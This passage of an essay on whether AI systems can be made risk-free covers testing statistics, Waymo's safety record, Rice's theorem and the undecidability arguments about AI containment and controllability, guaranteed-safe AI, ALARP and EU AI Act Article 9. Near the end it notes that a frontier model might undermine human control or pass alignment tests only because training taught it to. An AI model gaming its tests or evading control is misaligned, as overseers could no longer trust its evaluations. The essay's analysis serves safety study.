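3. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, or ten of the 10,000 files the tool handles in a year. The true number may well be zero, but a tool that discarded one file in 1,000 would pass a test of this size about one time in 20, so the provider cannot rule out that failure rate.

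| Clean test applications | 95% upper bound | Discarded files a year that the test cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten years |

The bound shrinks as testing continues, but it never reaches zero. A tester who wants 99% confidence instead of 95% has to replace the 3 with 4.6. If the tool discards even one of the 3,000 test files, the 95% bound rises to about 0.16%, or 16 files a year.

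The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that such reasoning assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. If the provider updates the file reader in March, the tests it ran in January are evidence about a different program. Tests that used only typed files are also poor evidence of how the reader handles scanned ones.

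The bound is also weaker for small groups. If 1,200 of the 3,000 test files come from group B, the bound for that group is 0.25%, which again allows ten out of 4,000 files to be discarded each year. If only 30 come from applicants who use an unusual file format, the tool could be discarding nearly one in ten of their applications.

### Driverless cars

The rule requires a lot of testing when the failure is as rare as a road death. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour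 would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That distance would only establish an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars are harder to assess because they have fewer failures to count. Injury rates are much easier to compare. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough for a comparison.

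When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's experimental cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs driverless taxis and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so the total has almost certainly passed 275 million.

Waymo has still not met the 2016 standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker* lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old man. A car travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The human benchmark includes every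 road death, regardless of who was to blame. If the San Francisco death counts against Waymo, the required distance under the same method rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical finding on deaths alone, but their mileage does support claims about more common kinds of harm. They had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury.

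These are a company's figures about its own product, though they come from crash reports that it must file with the regulator. IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts the injury crash rate 81% below that of human drivers.

The comparison has limits. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out motorways, and the cities where the company operates get little snow. Waymo also pools the miles of many software versions, which makes it harder to assume that the system did not change. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman adds that Waymo's cars are newer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old, and that newer cars are much safer. A fairer benchmark would therefore have a lower death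 rate, and Waymo would need more miles to show that its cars do better.

Nothing here suggests that the risk could fall to zero. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Even if a self-driving car never made a mistake, other drivers could still cause it to crash.

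### What Rice's theorem rules out

Testing only samples what a system does. Analysing the program itself also has limits, because the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no single method can determine what every program will do.

His theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as "never produces a harmful output". It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can check by counting. If some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

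The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing. He showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. For harmful outputs, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm checker, which can tell for any program whether it will ever produce a harmful output.
2. Take any program M and any input, and ask whether M stops on that input.
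3. Write a new program that runs M on the input, throws away whatever M produces, and then produces a harmful output.
4. If M stops, the new program goes on to do harm. If M runs for ever, the new program never reaches its harmful line.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore settles whether M stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can settle this for every M, so the perfect harm checker cannot exist.

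In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this reasoning to superintelligent AI, as Haider recounts in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. They imagined an AI whose code includes an instruction to harm humans, and showed that no algorithm can decide in every case whether the AI will carry it out.

The theorem only rules out a single checker that works for all programs. Somebody may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and the theorem gives no reason to think that any particular program is dangerous. It also allows for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Practical verification tools work this way, and an engineer who gets this answer can simplify the program until the tool succeeds.

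The theorem barely applies to the applicant-ranking tool. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of steps on each file and then stops, so a tester could in principle try every possible file. In practice there are too many. An application of only 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, which allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different files, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The obstacle is the amount of work, which mathematical methods can sometimes reduce by checking whole regions of inputs at once.

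### Whether advanced AI can be both safe and general

Some researchers have used similar arguments against more ambitious systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. The result depends on their definitions, which are strict:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
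- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has at least some chance of solving it too.

Suppose the system under examination, A, is an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. The proof uses a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, or none, G stops at once.

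If A is safe, it cannot answer that G always stops, because giving that answer would make it false. A therefore does not give it, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can use the same reasoning to prove that G stops. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

Retraining A to handle G does not help, because there is another program that the new system cannot handle. Panigrahy and Sharan also considered a weaker kind of safety, which only requires the probabilities the system gives to be right to within 0.25. Even then, the system always declines to answer on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

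The mathematics is sound, but it shows little about harm. People have the same difficulty with self-referential questions. A man asked whether he will answer "no" to this very question can't answer correctly, although onlookers can see the correct answer once he has stayed silent. We don't usually conclude that he lacks general intelligence. An AI that could do everything a person can, apart from a few trick questions about itself, would fail the definition of AGI and still be very useful. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that the result doesn't hold under looser definitions, but they suggest, more speculatively, that very general systems might encounter self-referential tasks in practice.

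Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses can be completely safe, since anyone can check its source code. He focuses instead on a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because it is the hardest case and he expects technology to reach it eventually. He criticises researchers for putting so much effort into controlling such a system without first showing that the problem has a solution. He thinks the best they can hope for is "safer" AI.

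The lack of a proof that AI can be controlled does not prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is himself very pessimistic, that a claim that nobody can build friendly AI covers every design anyone might ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Rice's theorem does not prove control impossible either, because developers choose which programs to build and do not have to handle arbitrary ones.

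Yampolskiy's argument from severity is harder to dismiss. He holds that partial safety is worthless where the possible harm is human extinction. A 0.1% risk that would be tolerable if the harm were a lost job application could be intolerable if it were extinction. Haider starts from much the same theorems but concludes that people should accept a small error rate and focus on detecting and correcting deviations. The two differ mainly over how bad an error could be, and computability theory cannot settle that.

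### Building within provable limits

The most direct reply to the undecidability arguments is to avoid arbitrary programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that engineers have proved safe, and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. Rice's theorem still holds, but it doesn't rule out this approach, because the designers only have to judge programs they built this way.

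*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, a 2024 preprint, gives a simple example in which a second program, the judge, inspects each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. No output that the judge would reject can get out, however badly the main model behaves.

The provider of the hiring tool could use the same design. Whenever the software would reject an applicant, the filter would send the file to a recruiter instead. The software could then never reject anybody by itself, which is a real case of "no harm can occur". But recruiters would have to read all 7,440 files that the tool now rejects each year, and they would misjudge some of them, so people would still have a risk to manage.

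Melo and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Somebody has to write the judge, and nobody knows how to do that for most human values. The guarantee can also fail when a program runs the model in a loop, as AI agents do, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. A step counter can force the loop to stop, but a judge that checks outputs one at a time will still miss a fault that lies in the series. For example, a filter that examined each rejection separately would miss that the tool shortlists the two groups at different rates.

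Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone can check one fixed, finite system but argues that this has limited use. A certificate for that system does not cover every other finite configuration, and a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no algorithm can certify them all. The certificate may also stop holding when the system modifies itself. Staying safe after the next modification is also a property of behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it too. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

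This is a useful warning to anyone who certifies a system once and then lets it keep learning, but it is too strong as a general conclusion. According to the theorem, no single algorithm can judge every self-modifying system, though individual proofs may still exist for some of them. For example, the hiring tool could retrain its scoring model every night and still be unable to reject anybody, as long as it cannot alter the filter and the filter also handles files on which the model times out.

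### The case for guarantees

Some researchers believe that proof should become the standard for powerful AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro call proof the only path to controllable AGI. They propose that a capable model write a program together with a proof that the program meets its requirements, and that a much simpler program check the proof.

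David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme needs a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a driverless car, it would include how quickly the car can brake and how pedestrians may move. The specification defines, in the same mathematical language, which outcomes are acceptable. It might require that the car never hit a pedestrian who has been in view for two seconds. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, and produces a certificate that others can check. Where certainty isn't possible, the certificate can instead give an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

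In the hiring tool, this method could prove some requirements but not others. "Every file either receives a score or goes to a recruiter" is a precise requirement about the software. A programmer could prove it for all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ files without testing any of them, which would rule out the ten discarded files a year that 3,000 clean tests could not. Proving "No qualified applicant is rejected" would require a formula for who is qualified, and an employer with such a formula would have little need for the tool. The method would therefore remove the rare software fault but still leave 780 applicants misjudged.

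Machine-checked proofs have existed for ordinary software for years. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues used one to show that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years. Few companies would spend that much labor on so little code, and most AI systems are far larger and have no complete specification.

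Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has since committed £59 million of public money to extending the approach to AI through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. It aimed to build the necessary tools and try them in limited domains such as running an electricity grid. Neither this programme nor any other appears to have produced a guarantee for a general-purpose AI model acting in the open world. Established results are narrower, such as certificates that a network's answer will not change if its input is altered slightly, or the mathematical limits that differential privacy places on disclosure.

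AI can now do some of the work of writing formal proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote machine-checked solutions to three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and later models have written checked proofs of new results in research mathematics. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a proof checker goes through it step by step and rejects it if any step fails. The checker is small enough for people to examine carefully. Proofs that once took person-years of work could become practical for everyday software.

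Proofs that are easy to produce still don't ensure that the specification is right. Suppose the provider asks an AI to write a program that reads applicants' files, and to prove that every file receives a score. A program that gives every applicant zero would satisfy this specification. As AI takes over more of the work, it becomes more important that a person has read the specification and noticed what it leaves out.

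### A proof covers the model of the world

Even a correct proof of the right specification holds only as far as the world model is accurate. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with an attack on computer memory known as rowhammer. An engineer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. An attacker then makes the program rapidly rewrite the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the middle cell, although the program never writes to it. The proof is valid, but real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the diagram.

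The seL4 proof has the same limit, because it assumes that the hardware works correctly. The more a guarantee covers, the harder it is to get such assumptions right. Engineers understand memory chips well, but an attack on those chips still surprised them. A world model for a general-purpose AI would have to cover how people react to what the AI tells them, and no science of human behaviour is close to precise enough for that.

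Supporters of guaranteed safety reasonably answer that an explicit world model lets critics see what the guarantee assumes. Engineers can also choose cautious assumptions, monitor the system in use, and switch it to a safe mode when events depart from the model. This is considerably better than a system whose assumptions nobody can state. But people can only find out whether the assumptions hold by observing the world, so the rule of three applies again. If pedestrians have behaved as the model predicts on 3,000 occasions, they may still depart from it as often as once in 1,000.

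Some of the people most worried about AI do not ask for proof that it is safe. The same page says that a literal proof of safety is probably impossible even in principle, and that society is right to take justified risks. It argues that superintelligence would by default be disastrous, which is a claim about a very large risk. A reader can reject that claim, but not by pointing out that zero risk is unattainable.

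### Zero as a goal

Zero risk may still be worth aiming for even if nobody can certify that it has been reached. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Its planners assumed that drivers would keep making mistakes, so they set out to build roads on which a mistake would not be fatal, for example by putting barriers between opposing lanes and limiting speeds where cars and pedestrians mix.

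Annual road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020. Sweden's Vision Zero policy does not account for all of this decline, since deaths had been falling before it began, other European countries also improved, and people travelled less in 2020 because of the pandemic. Sweden also missed its first interim target, for 2007, by a wide margin. The continuing deaths did not prove the goal of zero false, because it was something to aim for rather than a description of Swedish roads.

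With AI too, an organisation that declares its system risk-free has a motive to explain away each failure, whereas working towards zero risk gives it a reason to investigate. If the department behind Robodebt had been aiming for no false debts, each tribunal ruling against it would have been a reason to examine the whole scheme.

Requiring zero risk before anyone may use a system can itself cause deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that cars put on the road before they are very good may improve faster and save more people overall, but a bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in early use, cites later RAND modelling in which early use prevented more harm than waiting. That result depends on the cars being at least slightly safer than human drivers when they are introduced, so it does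 not justify releasing a system whose risks nobody has measured. The EU AI Act also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable rather than zero.

The NIST framework warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive. Organisations cannot prevent every failure, and expecting to may lead them to waste scarce resources or fail to prioritise the most important risks. The provider of the hiring tool could easily make this mistake. To lower the bound on discarded files from ten a year to one by testing, it would need another 27,000 clean test applications. The same money might pay for recruiters to re-read some of the rejected files, which include those of 780 qualified people.

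## Deciding how much risk may remain

Since nobody can show that a useful system carries no risk, somebody has to decide when to stop reducing it. Safety engineers in many industries use much the same procedure to decide. ISO and IEC describe it in Guide 51, and Article 9 of the EU AI Act follows it closely.

1. List the hazards, both in the system's intended use and in any misuse that people could reasonably foresee. For the applicant-ranking tool, they include a file reader that fails on unusual layouts and an employer who uses the scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss.
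2. Estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
3. Apply controls in a fixed order. Start by designing the hazard out, then add protective measures against whatever is left, and finally give users information and training.
4. Judge whether each residual risk is acceptable, and then whether the total is.
5. Record who made the decision, on what evidence, and what would reopen it.

The order in the third step stops a provider from dealing with a fault by writing a warning about it. A warning in the manual about unreadable files only works if recruiters read it and have time to act on it.

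After each round of controls, the provider has to repeat the process from the start, because a control can create a new hazard. For example, requiring every applicant to fill in an online form would solve the problem of unusual layouts, but it could shut out blind applicants if the form doesn't work with their screen-reading software. If no combination of controls makes the risk acceptable, the provider must not release the system.

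The total remaining risk needs to be judged separately because small risks add up, and some affect the same person repeatedly. Suppose an applicant sends the same file to 20 employers that all use the tool. If the tool can't read the file's layout, all 20 will discard her application. Each employer sees only one lost file, and only the provider is in a position to notice that she lost her chance at all 20 jobs.

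### Rules for when to stop

None of these steps determines how low a risk must be. Regulators and engineers use several competing rules for that.

"As far as possible" (AFAP) requires every reduction in risk that can be made. On a narrow reading, cost is irrelevant.

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) takes cost into account but gives safety more weight. It comes from an English case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required the Board to make such roads secure unless this was not reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that shoring up all its roads would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert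 it, and may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must make this comparison before the accident and prove it afterwards.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), later quantified the idea. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into bands by a person's annual chance of being killed.

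| Yearly risk of death for one person | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if the risk is ALARP |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

HSE has no fixed figure for gross disproportion. Its guidance refers to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which heard that costs might reasonably run to three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the multiple ranged from two where the risk was low to ten where it was high.

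Let C be the cost of a control, B the money value of the harm it prevents, and k the disproportion factor. ALARP requires the control unless C is greater than k × B. An ordinary cost-benefit balance is the same rule with k = 1, so a control is required if the harm it prevents is worth at least as much as the control costs. In the narrow form of AFAP, k grows without limit.

With a fixed threshold, somebody chooses a maximum failure rate in advance, and the system passes if it stays below that rate. Nobody has to put a price on harm, but the rule gives no reason to improve a system that already passes.

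### What each rule requires of the hiring tool

Suppose monitoring shows that the tool discards ten of its 10,000 applications a year because it misreads the files. The best available remedy is a second file reader, which checks the first and sends any files they disagree on to a recruiter. It costs 40,000 euros a year and would cut wrongly discarded applications from ten to four. Each wrongly discarded application avoided would cost 40,000 ÷ 6, or about 6,700 euros.

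| Rule | When the provider must buy the second reader |
|---|---|
| AFAP, read narrowly | Always, and it must then look for ways to save the other four |
| ALARP with k = 10 | If sparing one applicant is worth at least 670 euros |
| ALARP with k = 3 | If it is worth at least 2,200 euros |
| Cost-benefit balance | If it is worth at least 6,700 euros |
| Threshold of 0.05% | Yes, because ten files are 0.1% and four are 0.04% |
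| Threshold of 0.2% | No, because the tool already passes |

To apply the middle three rows, somebody has to put a value on a discarded application. The tool shortlists 2,560 of its 10,000 applicants, so the average applicant whose file disappears loses about a one-in-four chance of being shortlisted. If the employer hires one in ten shortlisted applicants, she loses a 2.6% chance of the job. If the job was worth 20,000 euros more to her than her next best option, her expected loss is about 510 euros. On those figures, neither ALARP nor the cost-benefit balance requires the second reader. If the job was worth 40,000 euros more, ALARP with a factor of ten does require it.

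The sum leaves out the wrong of never having been considered, which has no market price. Adding 200 euros for it would change the answer under ALARP, and adding 7,000 would change it under every rule that counts money. The figure "ten in 10,000" also doesn't show who the ten applicants are. If most of them are blind people whose software produces an unusual layout, the provider has a discrimination problem.

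HSE's bands can't be used to fill in the missing value. A rate of one in 1,000 matches HSE's upper limit for workers only by coincidence, because that limit is for deaths.

Comparing controls is easier than putting a price on the harm. If a recruiter costs 40 euros an hour and takes ten minutes over a file, 40,000 euros pays for a second reading of 6,000 of the 7,440 rejected files. A random 6,000 would include about 630 of the 780 qualified applicants the tool rejects. Recruiters who recognised seven in ten of them would return about 440 people to consideration, at roughly 90 euros each. A provider that watched only its threshold for discarded files would buy the second reader and miss this.

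### How Article 9 changed

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, used the AFAP rule. The European Parliament proposed softer wording in June 2023, and the final Act of June 2024 adopted some of that wording. The appendix to *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reprints the draft, and the final text is available at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

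| | Commission's draft | Parliament's version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Test for what remains | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Residual risks that count | any | the relevant ones | the relevant ones |
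| Experts and outside stakeholders | not mentioned | involved "when relevant" | not mentioned |
| Paragraph of Article 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The final Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information. This limit came from the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The final text leaves out Parliament's proposal to weigh risk controls against a system's benefits.

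It is hard to tell from the Act whether the provider must buy a second file reader. Doing so is clearly technically feasible, and the phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so on a literal reading the provider must buy it. But the Act also refers to "appropriate and targeted" measures and to "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out, which suggests that some measures can be disproportionate. One could also argue for a plain cost-benefit test, since the Act's first article lists support for innovation among its purposes.

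Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds ALARP in the final text. He matches the practices the Act bans to the intolerable band, high-risk systems to the middle band, and everything else to the broadly acceptable band. The comparison helps describe the Act's structure, but it is less secure as a reading of Article 9, which never mentions gross disproportion. The Act also sorts systems by their use, so recruitment software is high-risk even if it hardly ever makes a mistake, whereas HSE's bands depend on measured risk.

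No court is likely to settle the question before the duties start to apply in December 2027. Until then, a careful provider would apply every feasible design measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and record why it rejected the others. This would satisfy ALARP and the cost-benefit balance, but it would not satisfy a judge who read "technically feasible" literally.

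Many guides still quote the draft. Even artificialintelligenceact.eu summarizes the final article as requiring providers to reduce risks "as much as possible", and it gives August 2026 as the starting date, which the 2026 amendments have since moved. A guide is probably based on the draft if it places the rule on residual risk in Article 9(4) or calls the company that deploys a system its "user". Most of the academic literature on Article 9 appeared in 2022 and 2023 and is probably based on the draft too.

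### The lesson from medical devices

Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing during the negotiations, argued against AFAP based on what had happened with medical devices. European law already required device manufacturers to reduce risk as far as possible. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, treated this requirement as nearly equivalent to ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and ISO then clarified that in Europe, manufacturers had to reduce all risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations.

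The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep weighing costs but to leave the analysis out of the safety file, and one advised that "you should create a separate document for that purpose".

In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" controls as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that the state of the art is often little more than what leading companies currently do. They cite Google, which announced that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted from AI because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If large firms set the state of the art, such a decision lowers the standard for everybody without anyone having asked whether the public is better off.

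They prefer a rule that openly takes into account the expense of reducing risk. It would also have to count lost usefulness, since an electrosurgical instrument set below its working power is safer but useless. And it would have to ignore trivial risks, so that effort goes to the risks that matter. They suggest ALARP as a compromise because it favours caution, and because some practitioners raise the disproportion factor as the possible harm grows. They argue that this suits AI because some of its gravest harms are improbable.

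The argument is persuasive on its main point. Companies can always add another control, so a rule that sets no stopping point leaves them to choose one in private. The evidence for concealment is weaker. It consists of consultants' advice and a complaint from certifiers, and nobody counted how many manufacturers followed the advice. The EU's legislators seem to have accepted part of the criticism, because the 2017 medical devices regulation defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without harming the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission copied much of that regulation's language into the draft AI Act but left out the definition.

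### The case for a strict rule

A company that weighs costs against harms usually bears the costs itself, while other people suffer the harms. The provider pays for the second file reader, but the applicants who lose their chance of a job have no say in how much that chance is worth. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that providers have a commercial interest in resolving doubts in favour of spending less. They also grant that a strict rule has symbolic force because it shows companies that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness.

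The objection is stronger when fundamental rights are at stake. A right is supposed to protect people even when it would be cheaper not to. If an employer could deny applicants equal treatment by showing that it costs 6,700 euros per person, they would have something much weaker than a right. The European expert group's 2019 guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and exempt from any balancing. Under the guidelines, a system that leaves no ethically acceptable trade-off should not go ahead in that form.

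Most rights are not absolute, though. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets legislators limit them if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact, and courts weigh competing interests whenever they apply that test. So a rule can be strict about rights without being AFAP. An assessor could forbid some outcomes outright, such as a tool automatically rejecting applicants because of their religion, and use ALARP with a high factor for the rest. It would also help if someone other than the provider chose the factor.

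### Precaution in the EU courts

Supporters of a strict rule often cite the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is certain. The leading EU judgment on the principle, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), only partly supports their position.

In 1998 the Council withdrew permission for farmers to feed animals virginiamycin, an antibiotic that made livestock grow faster. It feared that bacteria would become resistant and spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk, and Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In September 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban, ruling that the authorities did not have to wait for full proof of the risk and could depart from their scientists' advice if they gave proper reasons of their own.

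The court also barred authorities from acting on a purely hypothetical risk. They may not aim at "zero risk" either, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm. They have to decide what level of risk society should accept, which the court regarded as a political responsibility.

*Pfizer* concerned what public authorities may ban, not what a company must spend on safety, so it applies to Article 9 only by analogy. A later case, in which the Commission sued the United Kingdom over its workplace safety law, is closer to the dispute over cost. The Commission argued that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave workers less protection than an EU directive required. In June 2007 the EU's highest court dismissed the action because the Commission had not proved this (case C-127/05). ALARP is therefore not obviously incompatible with European safety law, despite the Commission's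 view of it in 2010.

### Whether an acceptable risk makes a system trustworthy

In *Pfizer*, the court remarked that scientific experts have neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) start from a similar thought in their well-known criticism of the AI Act, *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They argue that the Act equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk and leaves it mainly to developers to judge which risks are acceptable.

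They show that the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which announced an "ecosystem of trust", did not mention acceptable risk, while the expert group's guidelines used the idea often. The draft Act bans uses with unacceptable risks and requires the residual risks of high-risk systems to be acceptable. A system that passes an assessment before it goes on the market may then count as trustworthy, although in their view institutions have to maintain trustworthiness over time through controls, communication and accountability.

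Laux and colleagues also doubt that the method will win people's trust, and after reviewing 71 papers on AI in the public sector, they call the Act's prospects uncertain. Studies find that people who trust the institutions managing a risk are more likely to accept it, but it is unclear whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If trust comes first, people must trust the regulators before a certificate can reassure them. If acceptance comes first, people's own view of the technology matters most, and it may differ greatly from the experts' view. More openness doesn't always help either. When Britain began to publish yearly reports on animal experiments, public mistrust of scientists seems to have grown.

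Article 9 of the Act describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life and requires the provider to take account of what it learns once the system is in use, so the judgement is not final. The Commission's draft said much the same, so the criticism that the Act sets a single clear cut-off before release was somewhat overstated from the start.

The final Act also gives the people affected a larger role. They can complain to a regulator and, for many high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision about them. Some deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. These additions answer part of the criticism, but they apply after the provider has chosen its threshold. Parliament's clause on experts and stakeholders would have brought outsiders into that choice, but the final text does not contain it.

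*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a more general defence, describing the Act as a system of governance in which risk rules supply proxies for trustworthiness. Someone who sees the CE mark, the label that declares conformity with EU law, does not have to examine the software, because regulators supervise the conditions for using the mark. People rely on electrical plugs in the same way. But the reliability of a proxy depends on the checks behind it, and the provider of a recruitment tool normally assesses its own product.

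The criticism is therefore partly right. A system deserves reliance partly because its risk is acceptable, and regulators can't avoid judging what is acceptable. But that judgement can mislead when people forget that somebody made it. "The risk is acceptable" means that a particular person, with particular interests, decided that 780 mistaken rejections a year were tolerable, even though the phrase sounds like a description of the software. In Robodebt, officials and the Ombudsman were satisfied with a scheme that the people receiving its letters had good reason to reject. The fifth step of the procedure, recording who decided and why, at least gives an applicant or a regulator something to dispute.

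### Frontier AI models

The problem is harder for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. There are no accident statistics from which to calculate a rate for the harms they worry about most, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a company's alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them.

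Many developers have therefore set thresholds for what a model can do, rather than limits on the probability of harm. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a "High" threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release a model that reaches this threshold only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets no numerical standard for "sufficiently".

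The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, builds on the same approach. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's separate duties for the most powerful models. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must do the following:

- define in advance what would make each serious risk acceptable, normally by means of measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached;
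- leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail;
- hold back the model, or take further measures, if it finds the risk unacceptable.

The code requires a company to set a limit on risk but, unlike HSE's bands, lets the company choose the level. A company willing to accept a lot of risk could satisfy much of the rule by setting a high limit, though the regulator can still challenge that choice.

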